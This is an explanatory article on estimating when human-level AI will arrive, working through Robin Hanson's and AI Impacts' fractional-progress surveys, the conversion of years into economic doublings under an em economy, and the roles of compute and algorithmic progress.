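# Estimating timelines to human-level AI from economic doubling times and input growth

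## What is being estimated, and from what quantities

One way to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people is to ask researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their branch of the field covered over some past period. If a branch covered a tenth of the distance in twenty years, then at the same pace the whole distance takes two hundred. A forecaster can then restate the remaining wait as an amount of growth, such as a number of doublings of the world economy or tenfold increases in computing. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), from the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, applies this extrapolation to several sets of survey answers. Its headline estimates of the median wait range from 32 to 372 years after 2020.

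### Human-level AI and human-level subfields

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people. Cognitive tasks involve processing information, solving problems, making decisions or thinking creatively. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives writing and programming as examples and distinguishes them from physical tasks. Its glossary defines a near-synonym, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

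AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any cost from one that can do it for no more than a person would cost. The second kind is the one that matters for jobs and economic growth, and it could arrive later. The usual definition requires a machine to be at least as good as a person at every skill. AI Impacts notes that the first machine to meet this definition will be far better than people at many skills, because machines will not reach human level at every skill at the same time.

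Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) included cost in their definition of human-level AI in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023, they asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast of 1,714 people gave even odds by 2047. They asked another 774 people when machines would be able to take over every occupation on the same terms, and that combined forecast reached even odds only in 2116. They do not know why two nearly equivalent questions produced dates 69 years apart, though they suspect an effect of the wording. The size of the gap is a good reason to check a forecast's definition before interpreting its date.

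*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to cost or economic value. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Extending a line through those two scores to predict the year of 100% would be unreliable, because each total averages very uneven parts. GPT-5, for example, earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

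The same unevenness separates progress in a subfield from progress toward human-level AI. A subfield is a branch of AI research with its own tasks, such as language processing or robotic grasping. It reaches human level when software does those tasks roughly as well as people do, whatever else the software can or cannot do. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to picture three points: A, where their area stood when they began working in it; B, where it stood at the time of the survey; and C, where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there. A fractional progress estimate is a researcher's judgement of the share of that distance already covered:

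$$\text{fraction} = \frac{B - A}{C - A}$$

No scale exists for measuring A, B and C, so the number is an impression. It is relative to where the area stood when the period began, not to zero ability.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose measuring where a system falls in the range of human scores for each faculty separately, using a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system might score above the median person in some faculties and below in others. They expect a serious weakness in even one faculty to leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

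A forecaster with a date for each subfield still needs a rule for combining them into a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If five subfields need 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 years, this rule gives 100 years, while requiring every subfield to reach human level gives 400. Human-level AI could also arrive sooner than the median date if methods from the fastest subfields work in the others. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists this as one possible reason why researchers' direct forecasts are earlier than their progress estimates imply. Researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to supply the full range of human skills. General-purpose models, which translate, write programs and describe pictures within a single system, support that expectation.

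*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This could be one unified system or many specialized systems working together.

### Growth, doublings and orders of magnitude

An input is something people put into AI research: computing, researchers' work, money or data. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about five influences on past progress, namely researcher effort, cheaper computation, work on training datasets, funding, and better algorithms. Funding pays for computation and researchers, so a forecaster who adds growth in funding to growth in the other two counts the same thing twice. Algorithms are largely a product of research, so they are discussed separately below.

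Economies and research inputs often grow roughly exponentially, which means by a similar percentage each year and so by ever larger amounts. A quantity that grows at a constant rate *g* has a constant doubling time *T*:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The economic doubling time is the time in which total economic output doubles. At a constant annual growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so growth of 3.5% a year gives 0.693 / 0.0344, or about 20 years. (For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives approximately the same result.) Conversely, a doubling time of 15 years needs annual growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or about 4.7%. Both doubling times appear in the debate over AI timelines. Over a century, an economy growing 3.5% a year expands about 31-fold, while one that doubles every 15 years expands about 102-fold.

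An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. One order of magnitude takes about 3.3 doublings, so three take about ten. The unit is convenient because when quantities are multiplied, their orders of magnitude add. If spending on computing rises 100-fold and each dollar buys 1,000 times as much calculation, the amount of calculation grows by five orders of magnitude (two plus three), or 100,000-fold.

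Inputs can grow at very different rates. An economy growing 3.5% a year takes 67 years to grow tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. "Twenty more years like the last twenty" could therefore mean either one doubling of the economy or a vast expansion of computing.

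Exponential growth also makes it hard to say how far someone has come toward a goal. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman illustrate this with money. A saver who starts with $1 and earns 10% a year will reach her goal of $10 billion in about 242 years.

| Years elapsed | Money held | Share of the goal, by amount | Share of the way, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | almost nothing | 0% |
| 24 | $10 | 0.0000001% | 10% |
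| 121 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 50% |
| 217 | $1 billion | 10% | 90% |
| 242 | $10 billion | 100% | 100% |

After 217 years she has $1 billion, a tenth of the sum she wants. If she assumes that each remaining tenth will also take 217 years, she forecasts a total of 2,174 years. That is nine times too long, because she gains the other $9 billion within the next 24 years. If she had used the same method at year 24, when she had $10, she would have forecast about 27 billion years.

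A logarithmic scale corrects the forecast because it treats each factor of ten as an equal step. There are ten such steps between $1 and $10 billion, so the saver with $10 is a tenth of the way. Multiplying 24 years by ten then gives the right answer, apart from rounding. Straight-line extrapolation works on this scale because the logarithm of her wealth rises by the same amount every year.

A researcher who reports that a subfield has come 5% of the way doesn't say whether she is using a linear or a logarithmic scale. She may not have chosen one, or she may have used both. AI Impacts suggests that some respondents judge the distance covered as a fraction of what is left, expect that fraction to grow exponentially, and still answer "no" to a question about acceleration because the percentage rate is steady. A saver whose balance grows at a constant rate could also answer "no", even though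 she gains more dollars each year. This comparison doesn't establish that AI ability behaves like money or like its logarithm, but it does show that "5%, with no acceleration" is compatible with very different futures.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train AI models or run experiments. The usual unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A project's compute equals the money it spends on calculation multiplied by the number of operations it gets per dollar.

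Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute, or better performance from the same compute, by improving methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. Gundlach and colleagues define the first kind of gain as *f*(*C*), where an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*). According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is one halving about every nine months.

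Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. A laboratory that trains with ten times the compute and methods ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues start from estimates that, over roughly a decade, compute for language models grew by seven orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four, so effective compute grew by more than eleven.

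Their own experiments make that sum less certain. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Part of the apparent gain from better methods therefore depends on compute growing too, so a single multiplier for "algorithms" holds only at the scale where someone measured it.

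### The dispute and the order of steps

In a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years, and inferred that there was probably "at least a century to go". In 2016, writing about a future economy of ems (working computer emulations of particular human brains), he put the wait for a typical subfield at two to four centuries, and restated three centuries as twenty doublings of an economy that doubles about every fifteen years. Xu, drawing on interviews with Shulman, replied in 2021 that such a long wait would imply an absurd amount of computing if past growth rates continued. Hanson's conversion assumes that each doubling covers about the same share of the remaining distance, while Xu and Shulman expect end-loaded progress, in which later tenfold increases in inputs count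 for more than earlier ones. The underlying disagreement is about whether AI advances because its inputs grow or because time passes and people find new algorithms.

An estimate of this kind, with the checks that the dispute has added to it, goes in this order:

1. Collect a judgement of progress. This is a fractional progress estimate from someone who knows the subfield, along with the period it covers and any sign of acceleration.
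2. Choose the unit for the remaining distance, which may be years, economic doublings or orders of magnitude of some input.
3. Work out the implied inputs, meaning how much money and compute would exist at the forecast date if past growth continued, and ask whether anyone could believe the figure.
4. Choose a curve that relates inputs to progress. On a straight line every order of magnitude covers an equal share of the distance; on an end-loaded curve the last few cover most of it.
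5. Allow for algorithms and for serial time. Serial time is elapsed time taken by steps that must follow one another and that added inputs cannot shorten, such as waiting for one long experiment to finish before designing the next. Economists describe the search for better methods with an ideas production function, an equation for how fast new ideas arise, given research inputs and the ideas already found.
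6. Project the inputs forward to a calendar date, with attention to whatever might slow their growth.
7. Check the estimate against events. Scores on fixed tests are one yardstick. Another is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI completes with a stated reliability.

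## Asking researchers how far their subfield has come

In 2012 Robin Hanson went back to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had researched at Lockheed and NASA around 1990. He was most impressed by a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its descriptions as true and 7.9% as picking out something important in the video. Hanson admired this as progress on a very hard problem. The conference led him to ask how far the field had come in twenty years compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities.

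His own answer was 5–10%, and he had seen no noticeable acceleration. He thought progress had arguably even slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field gave roughly the same answer.

Researchers describe progress they have watched happen, and the forecast is calculated from their answers. Hanson calls this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on past progress, whereas an inside view would come from imagining the steps that remain. Dividing the work this way makes some sense because AI researchers know their field's past but, as Grace and colleagues point out, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

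Hanson kept asking until 2017, mostly people he met at workshops and talks, and collected about fifteen answers. He wanted each person to judge the field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because he hoped to avoid the bias that arises when people draw a field's boundaries in hindsight around whatever worked.

The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning 5% of the way along, and Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%, although he had seen progress speed up. Boi Faltings said that software for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed human level twenty years before. Peter Norvig gave no single number, but said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, that deeper question answering had far to go, and that document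 retrieval had far surpassed people in recall.

### From a fraction to a number of years

Suppose a subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace. The whole distance then takes 20/*f* years, of which twenty have gone:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{20}{f} - 20$$

An answer of 5% gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, 10% gives 180, and 20% gives 80. Hanson's "two to four centuries" comes from the same calculation without subtracting the 20 years, since 20 divided by 10% is 200 and 20 divided by 5% is 400.

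AI Impacts counts every wait from 2020, so it also subtracts the years between the answer and 2020. Mitchell gave her 5% in 2012, so her wait is 380 − 8 = 372 years, which ends in 2392. AI Impacts uses 372 years as its headline figure for Hanson's survey. The table shows the same calculation for all the numerical answers, which Hanson's post and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) both list.

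| Subfield | Person and year | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | not given | 0 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | already past human level | not given | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 73 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none | 172 |
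| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 175 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 176 |
| Probability in AI | conference attendees, 2012 | 5–10% | none | 172–372 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none | 372 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 374 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | not given | 375 |
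| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 375 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 376 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given | over 1,973 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,974 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,977 |

Mitchell's answer is the median, the eighth of fifteen. Leaving out the two answers that put constraint satisfaction past human level would move the median by only two years, to 374. But the median is sensitive to small changes in the answers. If any two of the five people who answered 5% had said 10% instead, it would have dropped to about 176 years.

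The formula also magnifies small differences at the low end. An answer of 4% gives 480 years left and 6% gives 313, but researchers probably can't tell 4% from 6% on an undefined scale. Cardie and Kautz both judged language processing, three years apart, and their answers imply waits that differ by about a century.

### Why the 2016 survey gave a figure ten times smaller

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine learning researchers a similar question, but about however long each had worked in their area. For a career of *n* years, the formula becomes *n*/*f* − *n*, and AI Impacts subtracted four more years to count from 2020. AI Impacts left out answers that put an area at or beyond human level, and used 107 of the 111 responses. The median wait was 36 years, or until 2056. For example, a researcher who had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered a ninth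 of the distance in that time would imply a wait of 45 − 5 − 4 = 36 years.

Hanson suggested one explanation in a 2020 email exchange with AI Impacts. He had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts sorted the 2016 answers by experience, it found large differences.

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
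| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

Using only the veterans' answers makes the estimated wait about four times as long as using everyone's. Hanson's estimate of 372 years is 2.6 times the veterans' 142. On a logarithmic scale, experience therefore seems to account for more than half of the tenfold gap, although eight people is a very small sample.

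A newcomer and a veteran would arrive at the same date if their subfield advanced at a constant pace and both perceived it accurately. The newcomer has seen less progress, but in fewer years and from a starting point nearer the goal, and these differences cancel in the formula. Since experience does affect the estimates, either the pace has changed, or some people misjudge it, or veterans and newcomers work in different areas.

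AI Impacts considers the first two possibilities, that most of the progress may be recent or that less experienced researchers may overrate what they have seen. A change of pace can produce very different estimates even when every researcher reports progress accurately. Suppose a subfield covers 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all twenty years reports 10%, and at that average rate the remaining 90% would take 180 years. A colleague who arrived for the last five reports about 8%, and at that faster rate the remainder would take about 56 years.

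A later result makes it less likely that veterans are just more pessimistic. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on how soon people expected machines to outperform humans at every task. If long experience made people pessimistic about AI in general, veterans should have given later dates in that survey too. The long waits may instead come from averaging over a long and mostly slow period. The comparison is loose, though, because the respondents come from different years.

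Reports of acceleration fit this reading. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Of the nine people in Hanson's survey with a recorded view on acceleration, four (44%) saw a speed-up, and all four answered in 2014 or later. Kautz and Legault both placed it in the previous five years, and Kelley in the previous two or three, so it began around 2011 to 2013, about when Hanson collected his first answers.

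Even his later respondents gave low fractions, because a twenty-year average hides a recent change. The formula gives nearly the same estimate for Legault's 5%, which included acceleration at the end, as for Mitchell's steady 5%. If half of Legault's 5% had come in the last five years, robotics would have been advancing by half a percentage point a year, and the remaining 95% would take 190 years at that speed instead of 380.

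The effect of the choice of subfields is harder to test. Some 2016 respondents named machine learning or deep learning as a whole, and their median answer was 32 years. The median was 44 years among those who named something narrower, such as robotics. This difference is too small for breadth alone to explain a tenfold gap. It is also strange, since human-level machine learning in general ought to imply human-level performance in its parts.

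The kind of subfield might explain the difference between Hanson's results and those of the 2016 survey. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. That survey covered only machine learning researchers, and AI Impacts notes that this may exclude subfields that human-level AI turns out to need. It also didn't require respondents to judge a field as people saw it twenty years earlier, so they could answer for "deep neural networks", an area that had recently done very well.

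Hanson's rule has its own drawback. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post on Hanson's book about ems, grants that some changes in AI over two decades are fads but argues that others reflect increased wisdom. Many older subfields may have been dead ends, and an accurate report of slow progress in a dead end is weak evidence of how long human-level AI will take.

The blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over more careful surveys in favour of an informal one that suited his views. Bayesian Investor does not take either side, and cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to balance inside and outside views. Two people could halve the survey's median, and a better sample would help with that, but it would not help respondents decide what 5% means.

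### The assumption of a constant rate

All these figures assume that each subfield will keep moving at the average pace its researchers have seen so far. Most respondents in 2016 thought the pace was rising. Both AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if it keeps rising, the extrapolated waits are too long. If the speed-up is temporary, AI Impacts thinks the veterans' longer estimates may be more reliable.

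Researchers' views about the causes of progress also cast doubt on a fixed yearly rate. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents to imagine that the cost of computing hardware had fallen 5-fold over some past period instead of 20-fold. The median respondent thought there would have been 60% less progress in AI. If that is even roughly right, keeping up the past pace of progress depends on hardware continuing to get cheaper as it did before.

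A more basic objection concerns subfields where AI can do almost nothing yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses Hanson's survey as an example of forecasting from past capabilities. He accepts that such extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence, but he thinks it fails badly for tasks that AI cannot do at all. If every current system scores close to zero on a test, a straight line could put success decades or centuries away, yet scores on such tests have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines.

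Erdil illustrates this with a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table doesn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, all prominent abilities by 2025, so someone extrapolating from it would have had no trend to extend for any of them.

This matters most for the longest waits in Hanson's survey. Dollar's "less than 1%" for robotic grasping is a reasonable way to say that the work had barely begun, but the formula turns it into a wait of almost two thousand years, far more than the answer can support. The 10% and 20% answers are more reliable because those subfields had made some progress to measure, though language software has since advanced much further than those answers implied.

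### Which subfields have to reach human level

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that human-level AI probably needs human-level abilities in most subfields, and so would probably take even longer than two to four centuries. If he is right, AI Impacts' rule of waiting only for the median subfield gives too early a date.

In his own data, the estimate depends heavily on requiring only most subfields, rather than all, to reach human level. Twelve of the fifteen answers in the table imply human level within 376 years of 2020, so if each answer counts as one subfield, requiring four fifths of them instead of half adds only four years to the median. Requiring all of them adds thousands of years, because computer-assisted training, robotic grasping and human-understandable explanation are so far behind. A definition of human-level AI limited to cognitive tasks could probably leave out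 grasping, but it is much harder to see how it could leave out explanation.

There are also reasons to think the median is too late. Bayesian Investor distinguishes two meanings of "subfield". If a subfield is a set of tasks, such as vision or language, the median is a reasonable guide, and the slower subfields may matter even more. If it is a guess about which method leads to intelligence, one or two successful methods can make the rest obsolete. The post gives the example of genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection and looked fairly obsolete by 2016 compared with neural networks. Hanson seems to use the word in both senses and gets fairly similar results for each, which Bayesian Investor takes as a modest reason to think the median is informative.

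The 2016 respondents also named a mix of tasks, such as speech recognition and computer vision, and methods, such as manifold learning and active learning. Manifold learning does not need to reach human level if another method can do the same work. Grace and colleagues conclude that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before AI as a whole does. Presumably, some of the methods are unnecessary and the tasks that researchers recognise as areas do not cover everything people can do. AI Impacts adds that some important subfields may not exist yet.

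Still, Grace and colleagues think it would be surprising if most researchers saw their own areas reaching human level very much earlier or later than AI as a whole. On that view, the median is a rough check on other forecasts but a weak basis for estimating a date by itself.

### Answers since 2016

The survey repeated its questions about progress in 2022 and 2023. Most respondents still reported a speed-up, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, down from 67% in 2016. The share who thought progress had been faster in the first half of their time in the area was 18% in 2022 and 17% in 2023, up from 10% in 2016.

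Grace and colleagues extrapolated the fractions in the same linear way and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The 2016 answers had implied 40 years from 2016. The expected wait had fallen by 21 years, though only seven years had passed.

The true figure might be lower still. Grace and colleagues give their formula as time divided by fraction, which yields the total time needed, including the years a respondent has already worked. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years. If the calculation did not subtract those years, the typical time remaining from 2023 would be closer to 14 years than 19.

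Both surveys also asked for dates directly. In 2016 the median direct answer was 40 years, the same as the fractions implied. In 2023 the combined direct forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 24 years away, five years later than the extrapolation. This is surprising, since people who see progress speeding up should name earlier dates than a constant pace implies. Perhaps they expected the last tasks to take longer than their own areas, which would support Hanson's point about needing most subfields. The forecast for automating every occupation was 93 years away, far later than the fractions implied.

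Direct forecasts have since moved earlier. A fourth round of the survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The corresponding date for all occupations was 2098. The survey drew its sample from venues where the leading AI companies now publish less, so people at those companies were probably underrepresented among the 1,580 researchers who responded.

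Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median year of 2050.

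In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, and 22.3% of them said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 24.3% expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. If Hanson's question used that definition as its endpoint, more than a fifth of the respondents would have to answer 100%. The rule AI Impacts applied to the 2016 answers would exclude these respondents from the median.

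## Turning years into economic doublings

An estimate of three centuries assumes that the world around AI research also keeps changing at its past pace. Robin Hanson expected it to speed up, because he thought that ems (emulated human brains) would probably arrive before AI built by the usual methods reached human level, and that they would make the economy grow much faster. He therefore used economic doublings instead of years to measure how long ordinary AI would take.

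He made the argument in a 2016 blog post, in answer to readers who thought ordinary AI would follow ems within hours, leaving an age of ems too short to be worth studying. His calculation runs as follows:

1. Three centuries, the middle of his two-to-four-century range for a typical subfield, contain 300 / 15 = 20 doublings at 15 years each.
2. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain.
3. An em economy might double every month.
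4. Ten doublings then take ten months.

Hanson considers ten months a long time, because ems would think much faster than people. He expects a typical em to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy. Fitting a century of thought into a month requires thinking at about 1,200 times human speed. Ten doublings would give ems at least ten centuries of experience, enough for a great deal of cultural change.

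The following changes to steps 1 and 2 move the answer by a few months, whereas the speed of the em economy can move it by decades. At 15 years per doubling, two centuries contain 13 doublings and four contain 27. Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century, and if they took the full century, 13 of the 20 doublings would remain instead of ten. His later post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* gives longer average doubling times of 20 years since 1961 and 24 years since 1980. At 24 years, three centuries contain 12.5 doublings, and ems arriving halfway would leave about six.

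### Why Hanson expects monthly doubling

One reason is historical. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a few eras of steady growth. Output doubled roughly every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it now doubles about every 15 years. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he puts the two jumps in growth rate at about 250-fold and 60-fold, and expects a similar jump to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. The 1998 paper gives a shorter range, one to two weeks, because in its preferred model the industrial era's doubling time eventually falls to 6.3 years. Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous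 acceleration could also explain why modern growth is so much faster.

The other reason is that machines are quicker to make than workers. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra capital is of little use without extra people. If factories could also produce substitutes for workers, the whole economy could grow as fast as the factories. Economists call this an AK model, in which output equals a constant, *A*, times capital, *K*, so doubling the capital doubles the output. A more cautious model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes diminishing returns and computer prices that halve every two years. When machines can replace human labour in this model, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months, or to under six months if capital and labour count for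 more in production, but the model on its own does not reach one month.

### What one doubling stands for

Hanson connects economic growth to AI progress through innovation. He argues that today's economy grows mainly by innovating, so it doubles only when people have doubled what they can do, on average across all sectors. He assumes that AI, as one of many fields that improve together, keeps its pace relative to innovation in the rest of the economy. On that assumption, if a subfield covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years, while the economy doubled one and a third times, it will cover another 5% in the next one and a third doublings, whether they take 20 years or six weeks.

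Hanson says that growth has been steady, even though a larger economy has more people and money to put into research and so might be expected to innovate faster with each doubling. This suggests that something offsets the extra resources. One possible explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first.

A doubling in this argument is a step in the general level of innovation, not a doubling of AI compute, which happens far more often. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate it doubles every five or six months, or about 32 times while an economy with a 15-year doubling time doubles once. Misreading Hanson's twenty doublings as doublings of training compute would shorten his three centuries to a little over nine years.

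What he says about computer hardware also shows that his doublings are not doublings of compute. He describes hardware as one driver of AI progress, and expects it to improve more slowly in the coming decades, relative to other innovation, than it did in the past. He counts this as a reason for AI to fall behind other fields. If he were counting doublings of compute, slower hardware would make each doubling take longer without changing how much AI progress came with it. Xu and Shulman nevertheless read the doublings as growth in inputs, and much of their criticism depends on that reading.

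Measuring progress in innovation rather than years also makes the wait longer if the economy slows. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will begin to shrink in about thirty years because populations are falling. Hanson calculates that the world would then get only about 58 to 92 more years' worth of innovation at the recent rate, followed by a pause that could last centuries. At 24 years per doubling, that is 2.4 to 3.8 doublings. Three centuries of progress would take 12.5 doublings, so a typical subfield would get less than a third of the way to human level before the pause. Hanson says only that reaching human-level AI in time would be "quite a challenge".

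Economic output may be a poor measure of innovation, however. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that gross domestic product (GDP) tracks prosperity fairly well across countries at a given time, or within one region over time, but argues that it is a weak guide for comparing different paths that technology might take. Hanson's conversion depends on this last kind of comparison, because it treats ten doublings in a world of ems as equal in innovation to ten doublings in a world without them. An em economy could produce very different goods for very different customers, so it is hard to infer progress in robotics or language processing from a doubling of its output.

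### Adjusting the number of doublings

Hanson considers two ways in which ems could upset the constant relative pace. Both fit into one formula. Let *n* be the number of doublings left if nothing changes, *a* the pace of AI relative to other innovation (1 if it is the same as before), and *s* the share of economic growth that comes from innovation (1 if all of it does). Then

$$\text{economic doublings left} = \frac{n}{a \times s}$$

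The first adjustment favours AI. Researchers could inspect the brain circuits of ems in detail and experiment with variations, and might learn from this how to build ordinary AI. Hanson doubts this would help much, since programmers learn little from reading other people's tangled machine code. He thinks even doubling AI's relative pace is too generous. If the pace did double, *a* would be 2 and the ten remaining doublings would become five.

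The second adjustment raises the number of doublings. An em economy can grow without innovation by making more ems, just as a firm can double its output by opening a second identical factory. If half of the growth came from copying, *s* would be ½, the economy would double twice for each step of innovation, and the ten doublings would become twenty. With both adjustments, the factors of two cancel and the total is still ten doublings.

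| Economic doubling time | AI's relative pace doubles (5 doublings) | No adjustment (10 doublings) | Half of growth is copying (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 75 years | 150 years | 300 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 month | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |

The doubling time affects the result far more than either adjustment, and is also the least certain number in the calculation. In one of the two models in Hanson's 1998 paper, the next era's doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. If the economy grew at that speed, the middle column would give ten years.

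Even if monthly doubling is possible, it would not begin on the day ems arrive. In Angle's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson expected the change to take less than a decade. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, if the transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually three years after growth first looks unusual, and might grow a million-fold (about twenty doublings) in the next two years. On that timetable, the ten doublings that separate ems from human-level AI would take a few years, and growth would still be speeding up for most of that time.

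Some of Hanson's critics think that ems would make a much larger difference to AI research than a factor of two. Hanson describes an extreme version of their argument, in which a million ems are each 100 times as good as an average AI researcher and think a million times as fast. They would work 100 billion times as fast as a thousand average researchers, and could do three centuries of research in a tenth of a second.

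Hanson answers that an em running a million times faster than a person would cost at least a million times as much as one running at human speed. A million of them would have the productive capacity of a trillion people or more, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford to put them all to work on AI. He adds that fast researchers would also speed up every other field that does not have to wait for slow physical processes. The economy would then double sooner as well, and AI would gain little on the rest. (He also doubts that more researchers produce proportionately more progress.)

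Bayesian Investor is not persuaded, partly because ems may be more intelligent than the researchers they replace. He cites work by the economist Garrett Jones suggesting that 40 more IQ points would raise a country's productivity by 50%. AI research probably depends on intelligence more than most jobs do, so he finds it fairly plausible that smarter ems would more than double the speed of AI progress. But if AI research became twice as fast while everything else became one and a half times as fast, its relative pace would rise by only a third, and 7.5 of the ten doublings would remain. Intelligence would have a larger effect only if it sped up AI research much more than other work.

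The post suggests other advantages, such as cheaper training data and AI researchers who run faster than other ems. Its author gives Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when ordinary AI arrives, granting his assumptions about ems, but thinks *The Age of Em* would still be valuable if an em-dominated world lasted for one subjective decade, which would take three days at 1,200 times human speed.

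### When AI inputs grow faster than the economy

Compute has long grown faster than the economy. This is consistent with Hanson's premise of a constant relative pace, which only requires the gap between their growth rates to stay about as wide as it was when researchers made the progress they reported. According to the 1998 paper, computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for many decades, while the economy took about 15. The gap has widened since about 2010. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year, which means it doubles two to four times as often as hardware did before. The comparison is rough because one figure measures hardware and the other measures how much compute developers use, but the difference is large.

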